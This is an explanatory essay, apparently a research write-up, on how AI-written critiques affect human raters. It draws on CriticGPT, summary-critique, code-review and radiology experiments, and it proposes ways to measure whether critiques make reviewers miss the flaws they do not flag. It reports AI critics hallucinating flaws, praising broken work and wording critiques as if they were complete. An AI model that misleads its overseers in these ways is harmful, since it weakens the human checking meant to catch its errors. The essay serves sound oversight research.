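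Workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling error, such as a confused digit, and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Lack of knowledge also led them to reject good suggestions. For one table, the figure was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Judging a complaint about an unfamiliar encryption library is more like these harder cases than like spotting a wrong digit.

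A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, although this is only a correlation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference, and neither did starting the task with three wrong figures.

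Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, about the same as the other workers' 66%. The effort a response takes may also matter when developers present critiques. In the CriticGPT experiment, raters had to delete a false comment from the form, while in the summary experiment, raters could keep one out by ignoring it. Requiring a click to adopt a comment might let fewer false complaints through, but neither team compared the two designs.

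Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they couldn't tell how many mistakes came from over-reliance, meaning that the worker would have done better alone. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did compare assisted labels with a human baseline, and its 410 annotators shifted strongly towards a model's suggestions on subjective tasks.

Experts may be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. They first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors, 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. The researchers had told the experts to verify the AI's scores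 instead of copying them, but not that some were deliberately wrong.

An unfairly harsh score is the closest thing in this experiment to a hallucinated flaw. Experts disagreed with 40% of the harsh scores, 51% of the generous ones, and 10% of the AI's correct scores. Neutral responses counted as misses, so the experts did not actively endorse every error they failed to catch. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. The researchers excluded errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so obscure false complaints would probably be harder to catch.

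AI reviewers also give undeserved praise outside experiments. In one case from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), an AI reviewer praised a file of instructions for coding agents for its correct folder structure, even though the file referred to a folder that did not exist.

The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. According to Dong and colleagues, 17% of the revised scores on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one. Too much caution about the AI's scores would also have led experts to miss real errors. When they scored alone, all 12 experts accepted a video's explanation of meiosis that placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, an error the AI correctly pointed out.

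On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's judgments. However, one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. Against references based only on the experts' first scores, the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement may come from a second look.

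The experts first scored the videos alone, which may also have protected them from the planted errors because they could compare the AI's score with their own. A rater who starts from a pre-filled critique has no earlier judgment to compare it with.

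## What narrowed attention means and how to measure it

A rater can judge every comment in a critique correctly and still review the rest of the answer less well than they would have without it. Suppose a rater accepts CriticGPT's comment about the path check in the /safedir program but doesn't notice that the example code reports success when the file is missing. This is narrowed attention only if the rater would have been more likely to notice the second flaw without the critique.

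A rater can judge an answer for the first time only once, either with a critique or without one. Researchers therefore have to compare a group of raters who see the critique with a group who don't, using the same set of flaws that the critique doesn't flag.

### A formula and an example

Let f be the share of an answer's real flaws that the critic flags, a the share of those flagged flaws that the rater accepts, and u1 the share of the unflagged flaws that the assisted rater finds. The assisted rater's recall is then:

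f·a + (1 − f)·u1

Let u0 be the share of the same unflagged flaws that raters find when they work alone. Narrowing is u0 − u1. It can be negative, for instance if a comment about one unsafe line makes raters suspicious of similar lines that the critic did not flag.

In an invented example, an answer has ten flaws and the critic flags four of them:

| Flaws found | Of the 4 flagged | Of the 6 unflagged | Of all 10 |
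|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted rater | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Assisted rater | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The assisted rater's recall is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, the same as the unassisted rater's. But the assisted rater finds only 1/6 of the unflagged flaws, compared with 3/6 for the unassisted rater, so narrowing is about 33 percentage points.

Recall can rise even if a rater stops searching altogether. Suppose a better critic flags six of the ten flaws, and an unassisted rater would find three of those and two of the other four, for a recall of 50%. An assisted rater who accepts all six comments and looks no further has a recall of 60%, even though u1 is zero. The 50% increase in reported flaws in the summarization experiment is therefore compatible with no narrowing or with a great deal.

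### Displacement and anchoring

In the ten-flaw example, the number of flaws that the rater finds without help drops from five to one. The critic flagged two of the four flaws that the rater no longer finds alone, so those two still end up in the rater's list. This is displacement, where a rater takes from the critique a flaw that they would have found alone. Only the other two are lost to narrowing. A researcher who counted only the comments that raters add themselves would attribute four lost flaws to narrowing instead of two. Displacement could explain some or all of why raters in the CriticGPT experiment rarely added comments of their own.

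Displacement makes the critic look more useful than it is, although it doesn't lower recall. In the example, the critic flagged four flaws, but the rater would have missed only two of them without it.

A rater anchors on a critique when its tone or verdict pulls their overall score towards it. This can happen without narrowing, as when a rater finds all ten flaws but still gives a generous score because the critique sounded mild. Narrowing can also happen without anchoring. A rater might miss several unflagged flaws but still give the right score because the flagged ones are bad enough to justify it. Measuring both effects requires a list of flaws and an overall score.

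### Omission errors and saved effort

Psychologists studying similar problems in aviation use the term automation bias for people's tendency to let an automated aid replace their own checking. Skitka distinguished two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. Narrowed attention shows up as extra omission errors, whereas accepting a flaw the critic hallucinated is a commission error.

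In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students did a simulated flying task, tracking a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It stayed silent on six events. The students knew that the aid could miss things and that the gauges were always right, but they missed 2.44 of the six events on average. Students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Detection was therefore about 97% without the aid and 59% with it, which makes narrowing about 38 points. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which would make it 32.)

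The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions on an average of 3.92 of six occasions.

The students with the aid said they tried just as hard as the others, which suggests that omission errors aren't simply due to laziness. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argued in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that "complacency" is too simple an explanation. For example, an aid that raises many false alarms can use up the time people need to finish their own search, even if they don't trust the aid.

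Saving effort can therefore cause narrowing, but it isn't the same thing, since a rater who saves ten minutes on the flagged flaws might use them to search the rest of the answer more thoroughly. Total time spent doesn't show whether attention narrowed either. Raters in the summarization experiment took as long with eight critiques as with none, so reading the critiques must have left less time for something else, but that could have been typing rather than searching.

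### Stopping after the first finds

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss a second. Researchers call this satisfaction of search, because the original explanation was that the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviewed this explanation and two others. One is that finding a target primes people to look for similar targets. The other is that the first target occupies attention and memory needed to recognize the next. The review found some support for all three, but none accounted for all the results.

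A newer experiment strengthens the case for early stopping as an explanation for missed targets. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid faint faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each of the 36 main scenes came in three versions: one with an easy face and a hard face, one with only the easy face, and one with only the hard face. The researchers could therefore compare detection of the same hard face in the same place, with and without the easy one. Both the 60 lay participants and a smaller group of radiologists missed the hard face more often when the easy one was also there. The effect was largest in people who ended their search soonest after finding the easy face. This is a correlation between people, so early stoppers may also have differed in other ways.

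Raters working alone can also stop early after finding a couple of bugs. The unassisted detection rate, u0, already reflects the flaws they miss that way, and narrowing counts only the extra misses that the critique causes. A critique might make early stopping worse by giving the rater four flaws at the start. But it might also free the rater to think about other flaws, because it has already written up the ones it found. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared after they found it, apparently because they no longer had to keep it in mind.

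### Harder, unreported and less serious flaws

The flaws a critic misses are probably also harder for people to spot. If assisted raters accept 90% of the flagged flaws and find 20% of the others, the gap may be due more to the difficulty of the unflagged flaws than to the raters' narrowed attention.

A mammography study shows how large this problem can be. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 cases with the output of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Thirty patients had cancer, and the software failed to mark 20 of the cancers. The readers recommended further tests for 81% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, but only 21% of those where it had marked nothing. Another 19 readers, who saw the same X-rays without the software's marks, caught 90% of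 the first group of cancers and 46% of the second.

Most of the 60-point gap among the assisted readers arose because the unmarked cancers were much harder to begin with. Narrowing is the difference between assisted and unassisted readers on the unmarked cancers, which was 25 points. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays reduced the difference to 21 points (54% against 33%). For cancers where the software had marked only the wrong places, it was 12 points (67% against 55%). These cases are closer to a critique that comments on something other than the flaw.

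Adamo and colleagues describe the same bias in satisfaction-of-search studies. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so a researcher who looks only at second finds mostly measures the harder ones and overestimates the effect. Comparing identical images with and without the other target reduces this bias.

A rater may also notice an unflagged flaw but not report it, perhaps because the form already has four comments and looks complete. In that case the rater's attention hasn't narrowed, but the flaw is still missing from the data. If researchers count only what raters write down, u0 − u1 measures a fall in reporting, which may or may not come from a fall in detection.

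The mammography readers may have done something similar. Those who had the software also recommended further tests for fewer healthy patients, about 6–8% compared with 12–13%. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that some readers might have seen an abnormality and taken the lack of a mark to mean it was harmless. Researchers can check for this change by counting raters' false complaints about the unflagged parts of an answer. If these fall along with reports of real flaws, raters have probably become more reluctant to report things. If only reports of real flaws fall, raters are more likely to be overlooking the flaws.

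Tracking raters' eyes wouldn't fully show what they noticed. Adamo and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Asking people to think aloud gives better information about what they noticed, but it also changed how radiologists performed, since they missed fewer second abnormalities when they did it.

Narrowing can also be a sensible choice. In the ten-flaw example, the critique helped the rater catch two flagged flaws they would have missed alone, but led them to miss two unflagged flaws they would have caught. On the severity scale from the summarization experiment, a critical flaw counts about eight times as much as a minor one. If the two extra flaws caught are critical and the two missed are minor, the rater gains about 16 units and loses 2, counting a minor flaw as one unit. Narrowing is still 33 points,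 but calling this over-reliance would be odd, since the rater wouldn't have done better alone.

Searching less can be rational even before the rater knows what the flaws are. Suppose one answer in five has a serious flaw, and a critic flags 90% of these answers and never raises a false alarm. If the critic flags nothing serious, the chance that the answer has a serious flaw drops from 20% to about 2.4%, so most raters would reasonably move on.

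Alberdi and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that an aid could reduce the number of errors and still increase total harm, if it prevented many common errors but caused a few much more serious ones on rare, difficult cases. A medical aid could also lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. Researchers should therefore report narrowing overall, by severity of flaw, and by kind of flaw.

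### What a test needs

To measure narrowing, researchers first need a list of flaws that doesn't depend on what the critic or the raters report. They can plant the flaws or have experts find them beforehand. If they build the list from the critiques and ratings, it will omit any flaw that everyone overlooked, and the critic will appear to have flagged a larger share of the flaws than it did.

Next, researchers need a record of which listed flaws each critique misses. A critic can write a different critique each time it runs, so the record has to match the exact text that the rater saw. Researchers also need a rule for vague comments. "File handling could be more robust" might or might not count as flagging the hole in the path check, and without a rule they could easily decide such cases in whatever way suits the result. Raters' impressions can't replace this record. Of the ten mammography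 readers who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in earlier sessions, but it had missed about twice that proportion.

Finally, researchers need to randomize who sees a critique for which answer. The mammography study didn't do this, because Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after the first group's results surprised them. The readers without the software were also somewhat better at finding the correctly marked cancers, which could be due to chance but might mean they were better readers in general.

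Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, came closer to the ideal. They gave 120 medical students nine prescribing tasks, each with one medicine that would harm the patient. For each student, they randomized which tasks came with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The incorrect alerts flagged a safe medicine and missed the harmful one. Students missed the harmful medicine 49.1% of the time without alerts and 77.8% of the time with incorrect alerts, so narrowing was about 29 percentage points. They also left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of tasks with incorrect alerts, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

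The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the silence about the harmful medicine from the effect of the distracting false alert. Unlike those alerts, a critique usually makes at least some correct comments. A closer test would delete random comments from an accurate critique before showing it to raters. The flaws described in the deleted comments would be no harder to find, on average, than those described in the remaining ones. But the critic can find all of these flaws, and raters might behave differently with the kinds it misses.

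Such a test also needs a lot of data. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 385 independent judgments of unflagged flaws in each group. Judgments by the same rater are not independent, so a study that collects several from each rater would need more. Lyell and colleagues planned their experiment to detect differences of 25 points or more, and would probably have missed a fall of 10 points.

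### FindTheFlaws

Long answers with a trustworthy list of flaws are expensive to make. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for testing ways to help people or weaker models check an AI's work. A longer version, released earlier (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), explains how the team made and checked the flaws.

| Dataset | Material | What the experts recorded |
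|---|---|---|
| CELS | AI arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Problems in every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to advanced science questions | The first error |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to mathematical and technical problems | The first error |
| Adversarial MedQA | AI answers to medical exam questions | What is wrong with the reasoning |
| Python650 | Competition programs, with AI arguments for and against each | Whether the program works, and what is wrong with the arguments |

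CELS suits a test of narrowing best because its arguments usually contain several flaws, so a critic can flag some and miss others. The arguments average nearly three flawed sentences in surgery, about five in law and nearly six in Lojban. At least two experts reviewed each sentence. Sentences they disagreed on, about a fifth of those in surgery, count as neither correct nor flawed, so the remaining flaws may be more clear-cut than the ones raters struggle with in practice. Several flawed sentences may also repeat the same mistake, in which case flagging one effectively flags them all.

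The science and mathematics datasets are less suitable. If the key lists only the first error, a rater who finds a real error further down gets no credit for it.

Python650 has a different advantage, since its arguments against programs are much like critiques. Recchia and colleagues chose flawed programs whose bugs GPT-4 had missed, so at least one critic did not flag these bugs. But they recorded only that each program fails, so a researcher would have to describe the bugs before testing raters. Newer critics will also miss different bugs.

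The datasets let researchers score a rater's verdict separately from the rater's reasons, since a rater can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Experts found problems in about half of the Python arguments that reached the correct verdict. A rater who trusted such an argument could reject a bad program without knowing what was wrong with it. For the medical answers, Recchia and colleagues compared AI models with a single clinician, who recognized 44% of the flawed answers as flawed but described the recorded error in only 34% of cases.

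Recchia and colleagues used these datasets to test models, not raters with critiques. To measure narrowing with the datasets, a researcher still has to run a critic, record which flaws it misses and recruit raters.

Experimenters would also have to decide when a rater's description matches the recorded flaw. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model for this. It judged that experts' accounts of what was wrong with misleading Python arguments matched the recorded flaws only about 60% of the time, partly because people describe the same problem differently. If a grader recognizes only 60% of the flaws that raters correctly describe, a true 30-point fall in the percentage of flaws raters find will be measured as an 18-point fall.

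## What experiments show about flaws the critic did not flag

Neither of OpenAI's two experiments compared how often raters found unflagged flaws when they had a critique and when they didn't. Both teams had most of what they needed for this comparison. Saunders and colleagues had records of the flaw planted in each misleading summary and the critiques the rater saw. McAleese and colleagues knew which bugs contractors had inserted, and some of the pre-filled critiques probably didn't mention them, since the contractors had looked for bugs that a critic could miss. But neither team reported separate results for flaws that the critique mentioned and flaws that it didn't.

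Their results contain some indirect signs of what happened to the unflagged flaws. An experiment on code review comes closer to a direct test. Studies of radiologists measure the effect directly, but on X-rays instead of text.

### What raters added to the critiques

In the summary experiment, assisted raters took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many critiques from the model as unassisted raters wrote in total. Since assisted raters reported about 50% more flaws altogether than unassisted raters, they must have written roughly half as many critiques themselves.

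This looks like narrowing, but displacement could produce the same pattern. A rater may search just as hard but click on the model's version of a flaw instead of writing it up.

Similarly, the translators who started from GPT-4's error marks added few of their own, but GPT-4 may already have marked most of the errors they would have found alone.

The instructions in the summary experiment may have encouraged assisted raters to search less. Saunders and colleagues asked raters to spend enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. An unassisted rater has to read a good deal before finding anything, while a rater with eight critiques can look up the relevant sentences and might reasonably conclude that the task requires no further reading.

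However, according to the writers of the misleading summaries, assisted raters reported 0.24 valid and novel critiques per summary, compared with 0.18 for unassisted raters. One might expect a lower number if assisted raters had largely stopped looking for flaws. But the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.05, so the true change could be anything from a halving to a doubling. "Novel" also seems to mean new to the writer of the summary, rather than absent from the model's critiques, so a rater could have produced a novel critique by clicking on one of the model's.

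OpenAI published the data from this experiment, including the critiques each rater saw, the critiques they used or wrote, and the planted flaws. Anyone could use it to compare assisted and unassisted raters on just the planted flaws that the model's critiques missed. But the standard errors suggest that each group judged only about 80 to 100 misleading summaries, so this comparison would detect only a large drop in assisted raters' performance.

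In the code experiment, raters added comments less often than they kept or deleted the critic's, and their finished critiques were no more comprehensive than the critic's. This weakly suggests that raters found few bugs the critic had not flagged. If a critic flags 60% of the serious bugs, and raters find 30% of the rest without deleting any correct comments, the finished critiques should cover 72%, up from 60%.

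But raters may have found some new bugs and also deleted some true comments, leaving the total about the same. The bugs that the critic missed may also have been too hard for raters working alone, so narrowing could have made little difference to how many they found. The contractors who graded the critiques may also not have given raters credit for what they added. McAleese and colleagues said they inserted known bugs partly because contractors "may struggle to spot important issues that critiques miss".

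### Developers who start from an AI review

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. Developers reviewed programs with planted problems, starting from scratch, from a GPT-4 review, or from an ideal review listing all the planted problems. As in the CriticGPT experiment, they could keep, edit or delete the comments they started with and add more. They could also run the program and its tests.

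GPT-4's reviews contained 8.8 issues on average, and developers kept 7.1 of them (81%). Tufano and colleagues also report an average keep rate of 89%, which is higher probably because it weights short and long reviews equally. The final reviews contained 11.8 issues, so developers had added about 4.7 of their own, while developers without a GPT-4 review found 7.7. Displacement could again explain this difference.

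The planted problems are more informative. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, and developers reported a median of 50% with or without those reviews. The recall formula, f·a + (1 − f)·u1, roughly estimates the share of unflagged problems that the assisted developers found. If they accepted 89% of the flagged problems, those would account for about 37 of the 50 percentage points. The other 13 would come from the 58% of problems that GPT-4 missed, so developers would have found about 22% of those.

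This estimate is sensitive to the keep rate. It rises to 28% if the rate is 81%, and falls to 14% if developers kept every planted problem that GPT-4 flagged. The 14% figure may be the most realistic, since developers who started from the ideal review kept nearly all of its planted problems.

A detection rate of 22% isn't evidence of narrowing unless unaided developers found more of the same problems. Tufano and colleagues report how many of all the planted problems unaided developers found, but not how many of the ones that GPT-4 missed. Because both groups found 50% overall, any gain on the flagged problems must have come with a loss on the unflagged ones. The size of the loss depends on how many of the flagged problems developers would have found anyway:

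| Flagged problems found without AI | Unflagged problems found without AI | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 28 points |
| 70% | 36% | 14 points |
| 89% | 22% | None |

The first row assumes that the problems GPT-4 missed were of average difficulty. The last row assumes that GPT-4 flagged only easy problems, so its review replaced finds that developers would have made themselves and left the total unchanged. The truth probably lies between these two assumptions. Problems that GPT-4 overlooked were probably harder than average for people too, but it would be surprising if unaided developers had found nine in ten of the problems it flagged. Tufano and colleagues concluded that seeing the review had biased the developers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those it listed.

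These calculations combine the average content of GPT-4's reviews with the developers' median result, and they use a keep rate that covers all issues, not just the planted ones. The sample is also small. Each group wrote 24 reviews of programs with about four planted problems each, giving it about 96 chances to find one. GPT-4 had missed roughly 56 of the 96. Even if all 56 were independent, the researchers could reliably have detected only a fall of about 25 points or more. They published their data, so anyone could replace the table's assumptions with actual counts.

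Starting from the ideal review, a complete list of the planted problems, doesn't seem to have reduced the number of other issues that developers found. Developers given the review reported 9.6 issues on average, 4.0 of which came from it, so they added about 5.6. Unaided developers reported 7.7, about two of which were probably planted problems, leaving about 5.7 others. The issues that developers added to the review might have been less serious, however.

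The ideal review may have interfered less because it was shorter, with about four issues instead of nearly nine. It also contained only true and fairly serious complaints, so developers may have spent less effort deciding which comments to keep.

#### Different developers, the same lines

The clearest effect on where developers looked is that, as a group, those who started from an existing review commented on fewer different lines of code. Together, the 24 reviews written from scratch commented on 484 lines, compared with 407 for reviews that started from the ideal review and 371 for those that started from GPT-4's review. No assisted review commented on 263 of the 484 lines.

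Developers who started from the same review tended to comment on the same places, so together they covered fewer lines than unassisted developers did, although an individual assisted review did not clearly cover fewer lines than an unassisted one. For one Java program that converts numbers between formats, Tufano and colleagues compared three reviews written from scratch with three that started from GPT-4's review. The reviews written from scratch contained eight issues in places that only one reviewer in the group had mentioned, compared with three in the reviews that started from GPT-4's.

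About 60% of the issues in an average GPT-4-assisted review came from the shared starting text, so the reviews would have overlapped more even if every developer had searched as hard as before. A developer can also read a line carefully without commenting on it, so the line counts don't show that anyone read less of the code.

The overlap could still matter to a company that collects several ratings of each answer so that one rater can catch what another misses. If three raters each have an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of them will find it 66% of the time. If seeing the same critique lowers each rater's chance to 15%, that figure falls to 39%.

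Neither the time developers took nor their confidence would have revealed a problem. Those who started from GPT-4's review took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who started without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that they rushed. Their confidence was also similar, at 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.5 for the unaided developers. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the AI's.

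#### When a comment helps people find other flaws

Existing comments can also widen a reviewer's search. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 professionals and students each reviewed code, some with access to existing review comments. The comments helped reviewers find specific types of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

A comment about the path check in the /safedir program might similarly help a rater find other security problems, but probably not the misleading success message in the example code. If raters find some unflagged flaws more often and others less often, an average over all of them would hide both effects.

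### Cancers that the software missed

For decades, radiologists have used software that marks suspicious areas, and researchers can check its marks against biopsies or years of follow-up. The 2004 study of mammography readers found a 25-point difference on cancers that the software had not marked. A newer experiment with a commercial AI system found a larger difference.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge the same 60 mammograms twice. The readers first worked alone, then at least six weeks later with an AI that marked suspicious regions and gave each a score up to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI, or from about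 ten of the 14 to five or six.

Because the readers saw the same cancers both times, the difficulty of the unmarked cancers can't explain the fall. But the round with the AI always came second. If something else had made readers less willing to call women back for more tests by the second round, the researchers would have attributed that change to the AI.

The readers did become more reluctant to call women back in at least some other cases. The test also included 14 healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these women when working alone and 39% with the AI. As in the 2004 study, some of the fall may therefore have come from readers who saw a cancer but chose not to call the woman back.

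Marks on healthy tissue may have led to fewer false alarms because the AI's low scores reassured readers. The system displayed every region that scored 10 or more, so a mark could mean quite low suspicion. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three places on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on this mammogram when they worked alone, but only two did with the AI. A critic that describes every problem it raises as serious would probably not have this effect.

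#### One radiologist who relied on the boxes

Individual results can differ widely from the average. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays, first with boxes around suspected tumours and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The researchers placed the boxes themselves and told the radiologists that the "AI" caught 80% of abnormalities. Twelve of the X-rays had a tumour but no box.

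Two of the radiologists found more of these 12 tumours in the session with boxes. One went from seven to eight and the other from five to seven. The third went from eight to two. Another 12 X-rays had a box in the wrong place and none on the tumour. The published percentages imply that the third radiologist found 16 of all 24 unmarked tumours in the session without boxes and two in the session with them.

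The same radiologist found 99% of the tumours with a correct box, compared with 82% without boxes. But losses on the unmarked tumours cancelled out nearly all of this gain, so the radiologist's overall detection rate rose only from 79% to 81%. The other two gained 13 and 19 percentage points overall. Three people are too few to show how common such heavy reliance is, but one of them followed the boxes almost everywhere even though all three had been told that the boxes would miss one abnormality in five.

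If a company had a mixture of raters like this, its raters would on average catch somewhat fewer of the flaws the critic did not flag. Most raters might need no correction, but a few would give ratings that were almost entirely the critic's opinions.

#### When marking still helps overall

Marking helped readers in other experiments. In one, 42 readers watched 15 videos of virtual colonoscopies, each with one polyp, with and without a computer mark. They identified 74% of the polyps without the mark and 87% with it, and they looked at the polyps sooner when they were marked. But the researchers used only correct marks, so the experiment couldn't show how marking one polyp affects whether readers find a second one that the software misses.

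Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tested 12 radiologists on 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI support, accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means that a reader always rates a cancer as more suspicious than a healthy case. The share of cancers detected rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, just short of statistical significance. These results combine all 75 cancers, so the radiologists could have done worse on the ones that the AI missed, even though they did better overall.

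In an interview for RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers acknowledged that relying too much on a mistaken AI could lead radiologists to miss cancers, but considered this risk fairly low because several studies had found AI about as accurate as radiologists.

This argument is reasonable for software that misses little, but the same amount of narrowing can be a reason not to use a critic that misses a lot. If software marks 90% of cancers, a 32-point loss on the rest lowers overall detection by about 3 points, and readers still detect more cancers overall if they gain more than about 4 points on the marked ones. If it marks only 42%, the share of planted problems that GPT-4's code reviews mentioned, readers need to gain 44 points on the marked cancers to break even.

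A critic that flags 90% of flaws could still make raters worse at finding a particular kind of security hole if it never flags that kind.

### Searching less without missing more

People who search less of an image don't always miss more targets. Drew and colleagues (2012) ran two eye-tracking experiments comparing volunteers who searched images with computer marks to volunteers who searched without them. The volunteers with marks searched less of the image in both experiments, but they missed significantly more of the unmarked targets only in the first. The marks in that experiment mainly showed where a target might be, while the marks in the second helped people tell what an object was.

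In another laboratory experiment, people searching mammograms for masses also missed more of them when the computer's prompt was in the wrong place. They raised more false alarms too, so a general reluctance to report masses can't explain the extra misses.

The radiologists in the experiment by Gommers and colleagues also searched less, but their accuracy improved. They looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area with AI, compared with 11.1% without it, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the areas with cancer. Their total reading time barely changed. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair for the cancers the AI marked, but a cancer it missed would lie in the tissue that now got less attention.

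Marks don't always reduce searching. With boxes, the three radiologists who read chest X-rays covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and took about 5 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues measured this only on X-rays with a correctly marked tumour, so it doesn't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched when boxes were in use but none appeared on the X-ray. The session without boxes also always came second, so the radiologists may have been working faster by then.

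Eye movements explain little of the large fall found by Taib and colleagues. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation every half minute. Fixations were also about 0.02 seconds shorter with the AI, although the researchers' abstract reports this for the false alarms and AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

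In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane attributes the fall to a "contracted" visual search, but the measured change seems too small to explain it. The readers made one fewer fixation in 30 seconds, yet they stopped reporting nearly half of the cancers missed by the AI that they had caught before. They may have looked at many of the same places and judged them differently because the AI had raised no alarm. If raters respond to critiques in the same way, making them scroll through the whole answer won't help much.

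### How far the results apply to code and prose

Code reviewers also have limited attention, and how the code is presented affects where they direct it. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 professionals and students reviewed changes to several files. Moving a file to a different position changed the odds that reviewers would find its bugs, and they were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. A critique that sends raters to one part of an answer first could similarly make them more likely to find flaws there than elsewhere.

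But reading code is slower and involves more reasoning than searching an image. The mammography readers spent about half a minute per case, while raters in the CriticGPT experiment spent about fifty minutes per program. A tumour is visible in one place, but many bugs come from how distant parts of a program interact. A rater could look at every line involved in the /safedir program's false report of success and still miss the bug. They could also find it without searching the code, by running the program with the name of a file that doesn't exist.

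To check a comment, a rater may also have to look at other parts of the program, for instance to see whether an exception is defined anywhere, and may notice another flaw along the way. A radiologist checking a box on an X-ray rarely has to look outside it. But reading and checking a page of comments takes much longer than glancing at a few boxes, and a tired or hurried rater may have little time or energy left for the rest of the answer.

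Checking a summary of a long passage is perhaps more like reading an X-ray than checking a short answer is. A rater who has to find one contradicted detail in a few thousand words will often skim, and the raters in the 2022 experiment were told to read no more than they needed. Comments that point to particular sentences could easily determine which paragraphs such a rater reads. Someone checking a short answer can read all of it in a minute with or without a critique, so the critique can do less to change what they read.

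Mammography software and critiques also differ in what people can infer when something isn't flagged. When the software marks nothing, the reader can take this as a judgment that the woman is probably healthy. A critique with four complaints doesn't imply that the rest of the answer is fine, and might even make the rater more suspicious of it. But the wording of a critique can suggest that the list is complete. CriticGPT ended one review of an encryption program with "These are the issues that need to be addressed for proper encryption and decryption," which a rater could easily take to mean that they can stop looking.

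The radiology results therefore suggest that narrowing could well happen to raters, especially when they skim or trust the critic heavily, but we can't assume that the fall of 25 or 32 points on X-rays would be the same for code. The developers who started from GPT-4's reviews may have had a loss of that size or none at all.

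## Which flaws critics report and which they leave out

Critics miss some kinds of flaw repeatedly, so raters get few reminders to look for them. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a language model checked written engineering requirements for several kinds of defect. It missed nearly all the correctness problems, and its miss rate barely changed from run to run. Its results for incomplete requirements varied widely between runs. Running the model again might therefore catch more incomplete requirements, but it would catch few additional incorrect ones.

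### The examples a critic learns from

CriticGPT learned mainly from programs into which raters had inserted bugs. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT's function makes n separate empty lists. The rater changes the code to `[[]] * n`, which makes n references to a single list, so that editing one changes them all. Raters used a critic to check that their bugs were subtle. The researchers updated this critic twice, so later bugs had to be subtle enough for a better critic to miss.

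Each rater then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the rater's own description of the bug. The reward model used to train the critic was trained on these rankings.

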